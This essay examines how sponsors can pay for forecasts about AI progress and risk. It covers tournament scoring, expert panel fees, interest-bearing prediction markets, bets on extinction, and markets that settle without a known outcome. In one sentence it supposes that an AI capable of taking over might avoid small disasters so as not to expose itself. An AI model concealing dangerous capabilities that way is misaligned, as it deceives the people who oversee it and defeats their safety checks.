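Metaculus' *Introducing Simpler Fairer Tournament Scores* gives an example with five forecasters, 30 questions and a $1,000 pool. The best forecaster scores 40 on every question, an equally good forecaster joins halfway through, and a third always scores 10. Their totals are 1,200, 600 and 300, so the formula gives them about $762, $190 and $48. The latecomer earns a quarter as much for answering half the questions, so forecasters have a strong reason to start early and answer every question. Since June 2025 Metaculus has not paid prizes below $50, so the third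 forecaster's $48 would now go to the other two.

The formula replaced one based on the exponential of the score, under which one person could take over 90% of a pool. Metaculus' *New Tournament Scoring* describes how the site recalculated the prizes in its past tournaments under several candidate formulas. Adding questions should encourage more honest forecasts, but under the exponential formulas it also gave the top forecaster a bigger share of the prizes.

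Squaring still favours risk-takers. In the one-question contest with twenty people, anyone who reported 99.9% would take the whole pool 70% of the time. Metaculus calls its method "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions, and gives less weight to questions that are closely related. That condition is hard to meet in AI because one big advance in capabilities could change employment, wages and the use of AI at work at once, so 90 questions on these topics may provide far fewer than 90 independent tests of skill.

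### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues proved that a contest can't give everyone a strict incentive to be honest if the same forecasts and outcomes always produce the same winner. Their solution is a lottery called ELF, in which better forecasts buy better odds. With n contestants, each one's chance of winning on a single question is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

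where scores run from 0 to 1. One minus the Brier penalty will do.

If all twenty contestants report 70%, each has a 5% chance of winning. Someone who reports 100% instead has a 5.45% chance if the company releases its model and a 2.45% chance if it doesn't. If release is 70% likely, that averages 4.55%, so exaggerating no longer helps. But the lottery does little to reward skill. A contestant who knew the answer would have only a 6.05% chance of winning, which makes perfect information worth about $105 when the prize is $10,000.

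A second version, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win, but this may take many questions. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *WOMAC* that, with n forecasters, ELF needs a number of questions proportional to n log n, while an ordinary contest among honest people needs only log n. They know of no significant competition that has used ELF, and suggest that organisers don't want to pick winners at random.

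Questions about disasters are also harder to score. The scores in these lotteries need upper and lower limits, which rules out the logarithmic rule, and Witkowski and colleagues showed that a broad class of contests that reward honest forecasts can't rank people by that rule either. The sponsor has to use something like the Brier score, despite its weakness on rare events.

Srinivasan and colleagues propose an alternative without a lottery. When an accident with a 5% chance happens, an ordinary contest severely penalises someone who sensibly forecast 6%. Their method compares that 6% with a combination of the other contestants' forecasts, weighted to fit the outcomes as well as possible, which might be 4%. On real forecasting data, the method predicted who would do well on new questions better than ordinary scoring did. But they could justify its incentives only indirectly, and it might penalise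 someone who was right about AI when the other good forecasters were wrong.

### Metaculus' prize pools for AI questions

The largest prizes in Metaculus' Labor Automation Tournament are a long way off. Metaculus offers $35,000 for forecasts and comments on 93 questions, such as how many software developers the US will employ in 2030 and 2035. It divides the money as follows:

- $5,000 for the eight best commenters, due by November 2026
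- $10,000 for accuracy on questions that close by the end of 2030, due in 2031
- $20,000 for accuracy on later questions, due in 2036

If 100 people took part, the average accuracy prize would be $300, or about $3 a question, which pays for about two minutes' work at $100 an hour. The commenting prize averages $625 per winner and is paid years earlier. Metaculus judges comments on their reasoning, not on whether they turn out to be right.

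Contests for AI forecasters have larger prize pools. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* had $58,000 in prizes in spring 2026. The main tournament, held three times a year, offers $50,000 for 300 to 500 questions, and the MiniBench series offers $1,000 every two weeks for about 60 questions that software writes and resolves. Entrants may not intervene in their bots' forecasts. They must complete a survey to receive a prize and be willing to share their code or explain how it works, so the sponsor learns about forecasting methods as well as the questions.

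Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donate credits that cover some of the cost of running the models. Once someone has built a bot, answering another question costs very little, which helps explain why a small prize pool can attract serious entries on hundreds of questions.

The table compares the cost per question. The Metaculus figures, except those for the labour tournament, come from Metaculus' *Tournaments*, a list from October 2025. The last row is for the expert panel described below. None of the figures includes staff costs.

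| Programme | Prizes or fees | Questions | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniBench | $1,000 | 56 | $18 |
| Fall 2025 bot tournament | $50,000 | 364 | $137 |
| AI Pathways Tournament | $5,000 | 20 | $250 |
| Labor Automation Tournament, accuracy only | $30,000 | 93 | $323 |
| RAND x Metaculus Policy Challenge | $10,000 | 21 | $476 |
| One survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | $56,500 if all 339 experts answer | 5 or 6 | $9,400 to $11,300 |

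### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Prizes attract people who enjoy forecasting, but a sponsor may want answers from busy specialists. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people to forecast threats to humanity, including AI. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments. Over four months, the participants forecast alone and then debated in teams.

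The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, for at least three hours of work a week over 12 to 16 weeks. Someone who did the minimum work for the minimum pay would have earned $42 to $56 an hour. The notice also offered ten $2,000 prizes to people who filled in the application survey, with more accurate answers giving a higher chance of winning. This is similar to the ELF lottery, though the organisers used it to recruit people rather than to run the tournament.

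In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger described how the organisers paid participants. They set aside some of the money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, based on short-run forecasts scored with a proper scoring rule. Participants also voted on which teammates had given the most useful explanations, and the winners received cash. For the long-run questions, the organisers paid people for predicting what other groups would say. They also asked for people's own beliefs but paid nothing for them, and their report mostly uses those answers.

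The tournament's best-known figures came from questions that nobody had a financial reason to answer accurately. By the end, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and AI experts at 3%. Astral Codex Ten's essay on the tournament, *The Extinction Tournament*, reasonably replies that people with good records will probably try to be honest if they have no incentive to do otherwise.

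Paying for persuasion achieved little. The experts had started at 6% and the superforecasters at 0.5%, so the gap narrowed, but Karger thought persuasion was "largely a wash" overall. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Karger concluded that short surveys would be a better use of experts' time than four months of online debate.

How a sponsor asks about a tiny probability may matter more than how much it pays. In a related survey, members of the public gave a 2% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. After researchers showed the same people the odds of some rare events, such as dying from a lightning strike, their median answer fell to one in 30 million. Some may have copied the lowest number on the list. In a follow-up with the lowest examples removed, several people chose the lowest one left.

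### Fees on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's newer programme pays participants mainly for taking part. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel that will answer a survey of five or six questions about once a month for at least three years. The panel began in June 2025, and 339 experts from universities, AI companies and policy organisations completed at least one of the first three surveys. So did 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

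The panel pays experts $166.67 per survey, or $2,000 for a full year. Superforecasters get half of that, and members of the public get $8. These fees don't depend on accuracy. The panel also awards prizes for accurate forecasts, which it scores with proper scoring rules, and for the best written explanations. Murphy and colleagues warn that large prizes for the top performers could encourage extreme forecasts.

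The fee appears to keep experts on the panel. The number completing each survey fell by 23% after the first but by only 4% after the second. Murphy and colleagues excluded two experts for answering very quickly and explaining almost nothing. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, so the fee works out at about $227 an hour.

Better pay didn't mean more work, however. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes for half the experts' fee, and superforecasters were nearly twice as likely as experts to write more than 100 words about a question. People who forecast as a serious hobby may not need much payment, while experts have to weigh the fee against everything else they could be doing.

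A fee of $2,000 a year attracts some experts more than others. Employees of leading AI labs made up 18% of the people invited but 8% of those who answered, perhaps because the sum means little to them. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk seriously, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues found little change when they adjusted the results for these differences, but no adjustment can supply the knowledge of the lab employees who didn't answer.

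Other panels are cheaper, such as the Social Science Prediction Platform's, which pays academics $200 for forecasting at least 80% of the research projects it posts in six months, according to *About the Forecasting Panel*. If it posts 20 projects, that is $12.50 for each of the 16 required. After a year, the more accurate half of the panel also get $300. This bonus distorts forecasts less than a single first prize because a good forecaster can earn it without taking risks, although someone who expects to finish in the bottom half still has a reason to gamble.

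### Hiring proven forecasters

A sponsor that knows who forecasts well can pay those people directly instead of running a contest. Metaculus pays a team of professionals chosen from the top 0.2% of its users to publish forecasts and explanations for the labour questions. Ten superforecasters at the expert panel's rate would cost $140 to $170 a question in total, with each spending about 15 minutes on it. Two hours from each of them at $100 an hour would cost $2,000 a question.

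Forecasters paid a fixed fee gain nothing by exaggerating, and the prospect of more work gives them a reason to be careful. But the contest that selects them can still reward risk-taking. The Good Judgment Project gave the top 2% of forecasters by score superforecaster status and a free trip to a conference. Some of them must have been lucky, though their better scores in the project's LMSR market suggest that most of their advantage came from skill.

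### Comparisons with markets

*Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared a real-money exchange, TradeSports, with a play-money one, NewsFutures, on one season of American football games and found them about equally accurate. The paper suggested that real money may give people more reason to look for information, while play money gives more influence to good forecasters, because people can get rich in it only by forecasting well. But football fans study the teams for fun, so the result gives a sponsor little evidence about whether play money would persuade someone to spend a week reading about AI safety.

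*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) reports a more careful test of markets against scored polls. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a market or a poll and compared their forecasts on 261 geopolitical events. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the polls. But polls of people working in teams beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected the average for underconfidence. The polls' advantage was greatest in the early stages of long questions, which is encouraging for AI forecasting, although these questions lasted only months.

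Atanasov and colleagues (2024) found no significant difference between markets and team polls, and the elite group's advantage appeared in both. This suggests that sponsors should make finding good forecasters a higher spending priority than choosing between markets and polls.

Those experiments compared ways of collecting forecasts rather than levels of pay. Karger described another experiment that did vary the reward, in which 1,500 members of the public answered short-run questions. A third received nothing for accuracy, a third earned money under a proper scoring rule, and a third earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two groups offered these rewards did about equally well, and both did better than the group without one.

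None of this shows which method works best for AI questions ten or twenty years ahead. The nearest evidence is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. That doesn't help much in choosing between 0.38% and 3% because, as Karger had noticed earlier, people who disagreed strongly about extinction often made similar short-run forecasts.

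Some long-range questions can resolve early, but only as Yes. In 2025 the median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance below 30%, and another quarter put it above 81%. The question could resolve Yes in any year, which would give the low group a Brier penalty of more than 0.49 and the high group one of less than 0.04. It can't resolve No before 2040, so experts who expect slow progress have to wait until then to be proved right. If a panel pays as its questions resolve, people who expect fast progress will therefore tend to get their rewards first.

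## Questions that resolve late or never pay

Many questions about AI risk won't have an answer for decades, which causes three problems. Traders may prefer investments that pay sooner, winners may be unable to collect, or nobody may be able to establish what happened. Sponsors can mostly solve the first problem if they pay traders interest and don't just offer bigger rewards. But no subsidy can help a winner who has died, and more funding only sometimes makes it possible to find out what happened.

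### Why an impossible event can trade at 18%

Suppose a contract pays $1 if some AI breakthrough happens within five years, and every informed trader knows that it can't. No is certain to pay $1, but only after five years. If safe assets earn 4% a year, 82 cents invested today will also grow to $1 by then. So if the exchange pays nothing on stakes, nobody has a reason to pay more than 82 cents for No. Selling Yes for less than 18 cents is equivalent to paying more than 82 cents for No, so a few enthusiasts can hold the price of an impossible event at 18%, or at 32% if the contract runs for ten years.

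Delay also makes small risks hard to distinguish from moderate ones. A trader who thinks the event has a 10% chance will buy Yes only below about 8 cents and sell it only above 26 cents. A trader who thinks it has a 1% chance will sell only above 19 cents. At a price of 15 cents neither trades, so a reader can't tell from the price which estimate is better.

*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) summarises the economist Antweiler's account of why this pulls prices towards 50 cents. When Yes costs about 20 cents, a buyer of No ties up about 80. Correcting a two-cent error therefore offers a return of 11.1% on Yes but only 2.5% on No, so more traders correct prices that are too low than prices that are too high. Above 50 cents, the pull is downwards. Page and Clemen found this pattern in more than 500,000 trades on Intrade, an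 early exchange, where prices were fairly reliable near the deadline but biased long before it.

In a Polymarket market on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, No traded at around 96 cents for months. A trader who put in $1,000 stood to make about 4.2% for locking the money up for most of a year. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, used contracts like this one to estimate the return traders demand for waiting. They looked for Polymarket contracts in which one side stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week and didn't later reverse, and compared the highest prices at each length of time before settlement.

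Gebele and Matthes estimated the average return at 3.1% to 6.9% a year, depending on how strictly they defined the highest prices. If traders demanded the same annual return over five years, a contract on an impossible event could trade at 14 to 28 cents. Near-certain contracts were more underpriced the further they were from settlement, and correcting for the cost of waiting removed 48% to 88% of that trend. Gebele and Matthes acknowledge that some of the estimated return may reflect remaining doubt about the outcome, so the true cost of waiting could be lower.

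Maresca's results suggest that delay does less harm than this. He had large language models trade with one another in simulated markets where he knew the correct probability, and told them that the market would settle in either four days or two years. The longer wait added only 0.72 percentage points of bias, compared with about 6 points in theory and 4.7 to 10.9 points in Page and Clemen's data. Real traders know less about distant events, which makes prices set long before an event less accurate even without any effect from delay, and Maresca's design removes that problem. But language models may also be more patient or more consistent than people. Delay had a much larger effect on participation, with the models putting 17% of their wealth into the two-year market and 75% into the four-day one.

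### Interest helps more than a bigger subsidy

A sponsor can't overcome delay by funding a larger automated market maker. If an LMSR with b at $10,000 prices a five-year question at 18% and the right probability is 1%, a trader who moves the price to 1% stakes $28,904 to gain $1,884 if the event doesn't happen. The same stake in safe assets would earn about $6,260 over the five years. Making b ten times as large multiplies all of these amounts by ten, so the safe assets still earn more.

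Paying interest on stakes addresses the problem directly. If safe assets earn 4% a year and the exchange pays 3.5% on the market value of a position, the price of a five-year contract on an impossible event can get stuck at about 2.5 cents instead of 18. That is a great improvement for a question on whether AI will write most published software, but 2.5 cents is still too high for a disaster with a probability below 1%.

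In Maresca's simulation, paying interest removed about 83% of the loss in accuracy caused by the longer wait, and raised the share of wealth in the two-year market from 17% to 62%. Evidence from real markets will take years, because the schemes are too new for many long contracts to have run from start to finish.

Three platforms now pay something like interest, at rates they can change:

- Kalshi pays 3.50% a year on cash and open positions to eligible US users whose average monthly balance is at least $250.
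- Polymarket pays a 4.00% "holding reward", but only in markets it has chosen. Polymarket listed 13 eligible events in March 2026, on elections, political leaders and a ceasefire in Ukraine. None was about AI.
- ForecastEx pays a monthly "incentive coupon" on the market value of positions. Interactive Brokers, through which people trade there, gave the rate as 3.13% in July 2026.

These rates resemble those on savings accounts, so a trader who expects 7% from shares would still refuse to sell the impossible event below about 16 cents on Kalshi. The interest payments also shrink when a position loses value. In Maresca's example, a trader spends $500 on 1,000 contracts at 50 cents each and the price immediately halves, so interest accrues on only $250.

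A sponsor can easily budget for interest. Each pair of Yes and No contracts ties up $1, so 4% on 100,000 pairs costs $4,000 a year, or $20,000 over five years. An exchange that can invest the stakes safely could cover much of this without a sponsor. According to Polymarket's March terms, however, its interest payments came from its own treasury. Interest also rewards people for holding contracts, whether or not they do any research. Gebele and Matthes point out that a trader could buy both Yes and No in an eligible Polymarket market and collect 4% without taking a view on the outcome.

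In *New financial system* (2026), Manifold introduced 5% annual interest on positions in mana, its play currency. It then withdrew the interest in an update, partly because users were creating fake markets to earn it. The site instead relies on loans, which return part of a stake early. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* compares loans with interest for a trader who bets 100 mana on a coin flip that settles in a week, and who discounts mana by 1% for each day of delay. With neither, the delay reduces the bet's value to the trader by 6.8 mana. Daily interest of 1% cuts that loss to 0.07 mana, but daily loans of 1% of the remaining stake cut it only to 6.6, because they return the trader's own mana earlier without adding to it.

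Exchanges can also require traders to tie up less money. Kalshi got approval in March 2026 to let clients trade without posting their full stake, although Chepkova (2026) reported in *Kalshi Pushes Prediction Markets Into Derivatives Territory With Margin Plans* that the service was not yet running. On some Polymarket questions with several possible answers, a trader who holds No on many of the answers can convert most of the position into cash early, because only one answer can be right. Gebele and Matthes's formula implies that, in a race between ten AI companies, converting early could cut an 18-cent discount on No to about 2 cents.

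### Stakes in shares, and stakes that stay at home

Private bettors can tie their stakes to the stock market so that neither side loses its return while waiting for a question to resolve. Robin Hanson and Joshua Fox bet on whether the first AI systems to control more computing power than ordinary humans do would be copies of human brains. According to Fox's *Bets on an Extreme Future*, the stake is whatever $3,000 invested in funds like the S&P 500 on the day of the bet is worth when the bet resolves.

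Contracts that pay in shares also distort prices when the question is about AI. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI transforms the economy by 2035, and that a share fund would be worth three times as much if it does. If a contract pays in units of the fund, those units are worth more when Yes is right, so traders who care about dollars would price it at 43%, more than twice the true probability. To correct for this, a reader would need to know how traders expect shares to respond.

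In August 2026 five people bet on economic growth without setting any money aside. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if US real output per person is at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, in any quarter up to the end of 2033. They staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho, which implies a 20% probability of such growth. The sums rise with inflation, and the bet is "an honor commitment backed by reputation".

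On an exchange that paid no interest, Moll and Ho would have had to lock up $240,000 for more than seven years to make $60,000. Safe assets at 4% would have earned them about $80,000 over the same period, so they would have refused these odds even if they had been certain of winning. Bettors can avoid this problem by keeping their money until the bet resolves, but they have to trust one another to pay in 2034, so this wouldn't work on an exchange whose customers are strangers.

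### A contract on extinction is worthless to the winner

The price of a contract that pays $1 if AI kills everyone by 2040 doesn't measure that risk, because the contract is worthless to a buyer who won't be alive to collect. If the stakes earn full interest, a trader who puts the risk at 10% should still be willing to sell Yes at 3 cents, since the seller wins in every future where anyone can spend the money. The price will therefore understate the risk. Without interest, sellers give up the returns they could earn elsewhere while they wait, so they won't sell below a certain price, and the market price can sit anywhere between zero and that level.

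The same problem affects forecasters whom a sponsor pays by score. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, compares it to asking employees how likely their firm is to go bankrupt next quarter and promising to pay them afterwards. An employee who won't be paid after a bankruptcy does best to answer zero. A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts only if the forecaster can collect the payment under every outcome.

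A larger subsidy makes this worse. Suppose a sponsor opens an LMSR market on extinction at 3%, with b set to $10,000 and interest paid on stakes. Anyone who moves the forecast down to 0.1% gains $295 in every outcome they survive, even if the correct figure is 3%. Raising b to $100,000 increases their gain from the same distortion to $2,950.

When a disaster would leave survivors, the price of a contract on it depends on what a dollar would be worth afterwards. If the risk is 10% and a dollar would buy half as much after the disaster, a contract that pays $1 if it happens is worth 5 cents. Buyers who expect to need the money badly may pay more than 10 cents.

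### The Yudkowsky and Caplan bet

One way round this is for the doubter to pay first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who fears that AI will destroy humanity. Caplan (2017) published the terms:

- Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at the start.
- Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for US consumer prices, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before midnight GMT at the start of 1 January 2030.
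- If any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, the world has not ended.
- If a person deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world, Caplan wins. If someone builds an AI and simply lets it loose, Caplan doesn't.
- Both the right to the money and the duty to pay pass to heirs, although Yudkowsky's heir has to pay only after inheriting more than $200 from him.

The pessimist can now gain by being right, because he has $100 to spend before the end. The bet also seems at first to imply a probability. For someone who values a dollar equally in 2017 and 2030, receiving $100 in 2017 offsets a 50% chance of paying $200 in 2030. Taking Yudkowsky's side therefore suggests a belief that the risk is at least 50%, and taking Caplan's suggests a belief that it is lower.

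But people usually want some compensation for waiting, and the lender may never get the money back. The table shows the risk of doom at which the bet breaks even for a lender who would otherwise spend the $100 immediately.

| Return the lender wants for waiting, after inflation | Borrower certain to repay | 20% chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| 0% a year | 50% | 38% |
| 2% a year | 35% | 19% |
| 4% a year | 17% | Loses even if the risk is zero |

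Modest changes in either assumption move the implied probability by more than the gap between superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates of extinction risk. Readers of Caplan's announcement quickly questioned whether the bet would be settled. One thought Caplan was most likely to lose because the two men or their estates would forget to settle or not bother. Another expected Yudkowsky's willingness to repay to depend on how worried he still was about AI.

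The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan, since borrowers wouldn't repay those either if the world ended. A bank loan of $100 at 3% above inflation would leave Yudkowsky owing $147 in 2030 if the world survived, and he would never have to repay it if the world ended. If he could have borrowed at that rate, the loan would have been better for him than owing Caplan $200, however likely doom is. If Caplan would otherwise have saved the money, the bet's value to him likewise depends on the interest he could have earned. Doubling the money over 13 years is a real return of about 5.5% a year, and Caplan described the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level.

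The bet reveals a belief about doom only if the pessimist can't borrow more cheaply elsewhere, and even then the pessimist may have other motives. Yudkowsky wrote that the idea began as a joke about exploiting Caplan's record of winning bets, after he himself had lost several thousand dollars on two bets in 2016. He added that it didn't necessarily reflect a strong view.

In 2026, Caplan made a second bet, paying Greg Colbourn $250 for a promise of $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 2030 (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). The shorter term makes impatience matter less. A lender who wants 2% a year breaks even at a risk of about 46% that the world ends, compared with 35% in the original bet. But Colbourn would pay over 18% a year after inflation, so he would do better with almost any ordinary loan he could get, unless he values the publicity. Caplan adds that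 he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the time left.

Larger bets of this kind carry a risk that the borrower will default. A careful lender would ask for security, but a pessimist who locks up $200 to guarantee repayment has less to spend before the expected catastrophe than someone who never bet. A sponsor could guarantee the loan instead, which would protect the lender but give the borrower less reason to repay. It would also remain unclear whether the borrower fears AI or just wants credit.

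### Smaller disasters as substitutes

Another approach is to trade on a disaster that people would survive. Hanson has suggested a market in tickets to a survival shelter. The ticket price should rise with the fear of catastrophe. Fox replies that a ticket is useful only if the shelter helps in that disaster, the holder has time to reach it and the people at the door still honour tickets. All three conditions might fail if a hostile AI could kill everyone.

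A contract on a smaller disaster, such as an AI system causing 10,000 deaths by 2032, is more practical than one on extinction. Winners could collect, interest would compensate them for the wait, and a larger subsidy would pay for more research. But the price would only estimate the chance of that disaster, and the sponsor would still have to guess how likely it is to lead to extinction. At a price of 20%, this route adds a 0.2% risk of extinction if one such disaster in a hundred leads to it, and 2% if one in ten does. People who disagree about extinction risk mostly disagree about how likely such a disaster is to lead to it.

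Smaller AI disasters might even go with a lower risk of extinction. A disaster that kills thousands could frighten governments into controls that prevent a worse one, while an AI capable of taking over might avoid causing small disasters that would expose it. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also gives little support for using short-run questions as a proxy for extinction risk, since people who disagreed widely about extinction made similar short-run forecasts. Contracts on lesser disasters are worth funding for their estimates of how likely those disasters are.

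Some of Fox's readers worried that such markets would pay people to cause the disasters. Others answered that a terrorist can already bet against oil companies and then blow up a pipeline, but that this hardly ever seems to happen. Both points concern large markets, and a contract with $5,000 at stake offers little temptation.

### When nobody can establish the answer

Money does help when a question can be answered but the answer is expensive to get. Suppose a sponsor wants to know which of ten AI models have dangerous abilities that their safety tests missed, and a thorough audit costs $200,000 per model. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty if the sponsor will check a forecast only with some probability. The sponsor could therefore audit one model chosen at random and pay ten times the usual reward for forecasts about it.

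No audit can show whether an accident would have happened under a different law, because only one of the two histories took place. For a forecast about 2100, an answer will exist but will come too late to pay anyone. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose paying forecasters without ever learning the outcome. Their market works like this:

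1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds their own evidence and reports a probability.
2. After every report, the market closes with a fixed probability. If that is 5%, it lasts for 20 reports on average, and nobody knows whether theirs will be the last.
3. The final forecast takes the place of the true answer, because the person who made it could learn from everyone before them.
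4. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee. Everyone else is paid for how much they moved the forecast towards the final one.

The payment uses cross-entropy, which is the average logarithmic penalty a forecast would receive if the final forecast were the true probability. Someone who changes the forecast from p to q, when the final forecast is r, receives

b [r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

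This is the LMSR's payment with the final forecast in place of the outcome. Suppose b is $1,000 and Anna raises the probability that a licensing law prevented an accident from 10% to 20%. She gains $125 if the market closes at 30% and loses $37 if it closes back at 10%.

Anna does best to report the average final forecast she expects. If everyone after her is honest and interprets evidence correctly, that average is her own honest estimate, because she can't predict whether their evidence will push the forecast up or down. Her report could also mislead the person who makes the final forecast, so the last few people get a flat fee. For earlier forecasters, enough new evidence arrives before the final forecast to make misleading people unprofitable. With a 5% chance of closing after each forecast and a flat fee for the last five people, Anna has a 23% chance of getting the fee, so she still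 has a reason to do the work.

If everyone repeats the same number without putting in any effort, nobody improves the forecast and the scored payments are zero. This is an advantage over many earlier schemes, in which people could earn the full reward by all giving the same uninformative answer.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, which means that it is each person's best strategy if they expect it of the others. The proof needs a large enough pool of informed people and several assumptions:

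- Everyone is rational and doesn't mind risk, and everyone knows this about the others.
- They all start from the same beliefs and know that they do.
- Different evidence leads to different forecasts, so people can work out what evidence lies behind a report.
- Once the true answer is given, one person's evidence carries no further information about another's.

The assumption that forecasters have independent information fits people forecasting AI badly, because they read the same papers, test the same models and often talk to one another. If a popular paper is wrong, it will mislead the final forecaster along with the rest, and the market will pay people for agreeing with the mistake. The assumption that forecasters share the same starting beliefs is no more realistic.

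The main objection is that such a market may reward guessing other people's guesses. Lehmann gives the example of a simpler scheme in which two people label a picture and earn money if their labels match. Someone who recognises an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Suppose Anna has seen an unpublished safety test and puts a risk at 40%, while the market stands at 5%. In the theory, later forecasters infer from her report that she has strong evidence, and follow her. If she instead expects them to discount her report and finish at 10%, she earns most by reporting 10%, and the sponsor never learns of her evidence. Raising b gives her more reason to study, but she has to study the other forecasters as well as the risk.

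### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and his colleagues had earlier proposed a simpler method, reciprocal scoring. The organiser randomly divides forecasters into groups and pays each group according to how close its median forecast is to another group's. A group's median is usually more accurate than a single forecast, and large groups find it harder to collude. The sponsor can pay immediately, even for questions about extinction, which is why the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used this kind of reward for its long-run questions.

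The best evidence for reciprocal scoring is the experiment in which members of the public did about as well when paid for predicting superforecasters' forecasts as when paid for accuracy. Lehmann points out that the groups didn't predict each other, so this wasn't quite a test of reciprocal scoring. Participants knew that they had to match a separate team of skilled forecasters, and may have assumed that the team would be close to the truth. The experiment also used short-run questions, on which that assumption is reasonable. Nobody knows whether superforecasters are close to the truth on extinction, but reciprocal scoring would still pay people for matching them.

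Lehmann reports one other encouraging result, from Atanasov and colleagues' study of low-probability events. People scored against a combination of other forecasts were more accurate than people who weren't rewarded for accuracy, and about as accurate as those scored with the Brier score. But Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for questions without a known answer, found the evidence sparse and weak, and didn't yet recommend using them in policy or business. Many are so complicated that participants can't see how their answers affect their pay, so the incentive has no effect.

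### What did the 23% measure?

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel ran into this difficulty with one of its most quoted results. Its first report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance that AI progress by 2030 would best match a "rapid" scenario. Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed an error, and titotal, a pseudonymous writer there, explained that the survey had asked what percentage of the panel's own members would choose "rapid" in 2030. A footnote described the result in a third way, as the probability that panellists would choose "rapid".

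Even someone who reasons perfectly would give different answers when asked how likely rapid progress is and what share of a panel will choose "rapid". Suppose an expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% if it doesn't. The panel scores answers by squared error, so her best answer is the probability-weighted average of those two shares, 36%. Under a rule based on absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, which also differs from her 23% probability of rapid progress.

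Nobody knows how many panellists made this calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Bouchard also objected to the scenarios because even the slowest had household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers by 2030. An expert who expected less progress than that still had to choose the closest of the three.

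The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report's wording, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". It defended the question because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, and a vote gives the institute something to score. Karger added that if a panellist will say "rapid" whatever happens, it is useful to have that person forecast the other experts' answers. He also thought the mistake had little effect on the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the other results.

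A vote makes the question scoreable, but titotal is right that a single number can't separate a forecaster's belief about AI from their belief about the panel. Someone who expects rapid progress and trusts the panel may give the same answer as someone who thinks its members will vote at random. Larger accuracy prizes would only make experts try harder to predict the vote. titotal suggests asking for the probability of each scenario directly, without scoring it, and separately asking how the panel will vote. The institute could pay for accuracy on the vote and publish the direct answer as an opinion.

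## Who would buy AI contracts as a hedge

Hedgers, unlike sponsors, get protection in return for the money they expect to lose, so they may keep buying contracts for years without a grant. If enough people wanted protection against AI, informed traders could earn enough from their losses that nobody would need to subsidise the market.

### A 10-cent contract that sells for 13 cents

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI model will pass a stated threshold on a coding benchmark next year, and that a small software company would lose $1 million if one did, because its customers would leave. The sudden loss would also force the company to borrow on bad terms and lay off staff it will need later, which would cost another $500,000. The company buys a million contracts at 13 cents each, and each one pays $1 if a model passes the threshold.

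| | Model passes (10%) | No model passes (90%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company without the hedge | −$1,500,000 | $0 | −$150,000 |
| Company with the hedge | −$130,000 | −$130,000 | −$130,000 |
| Seller of the contracts | −$870,000 | +$130,000 | +$30,000 |

The company loses $30,000 on the contracts on average but still ends up $20,000 better off because it avoids the emergency borrowing and layoffs. It would gain at any price below 15 cents, and the seller would gain at any price above 10 cents.

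The seller now has a reason to study AI, because selling at 13 cents loses $70,000 on average if the true chance is 20%. If the true chance is 10%, the seller makes $30,000 on average, which would cover the $20,000 analysis that a typical AI market can't pay for. But someone who sells without doing any research would make the same $30,000, so the hedger is paying for the seller's willingness to take a risk as well as for knowledge.

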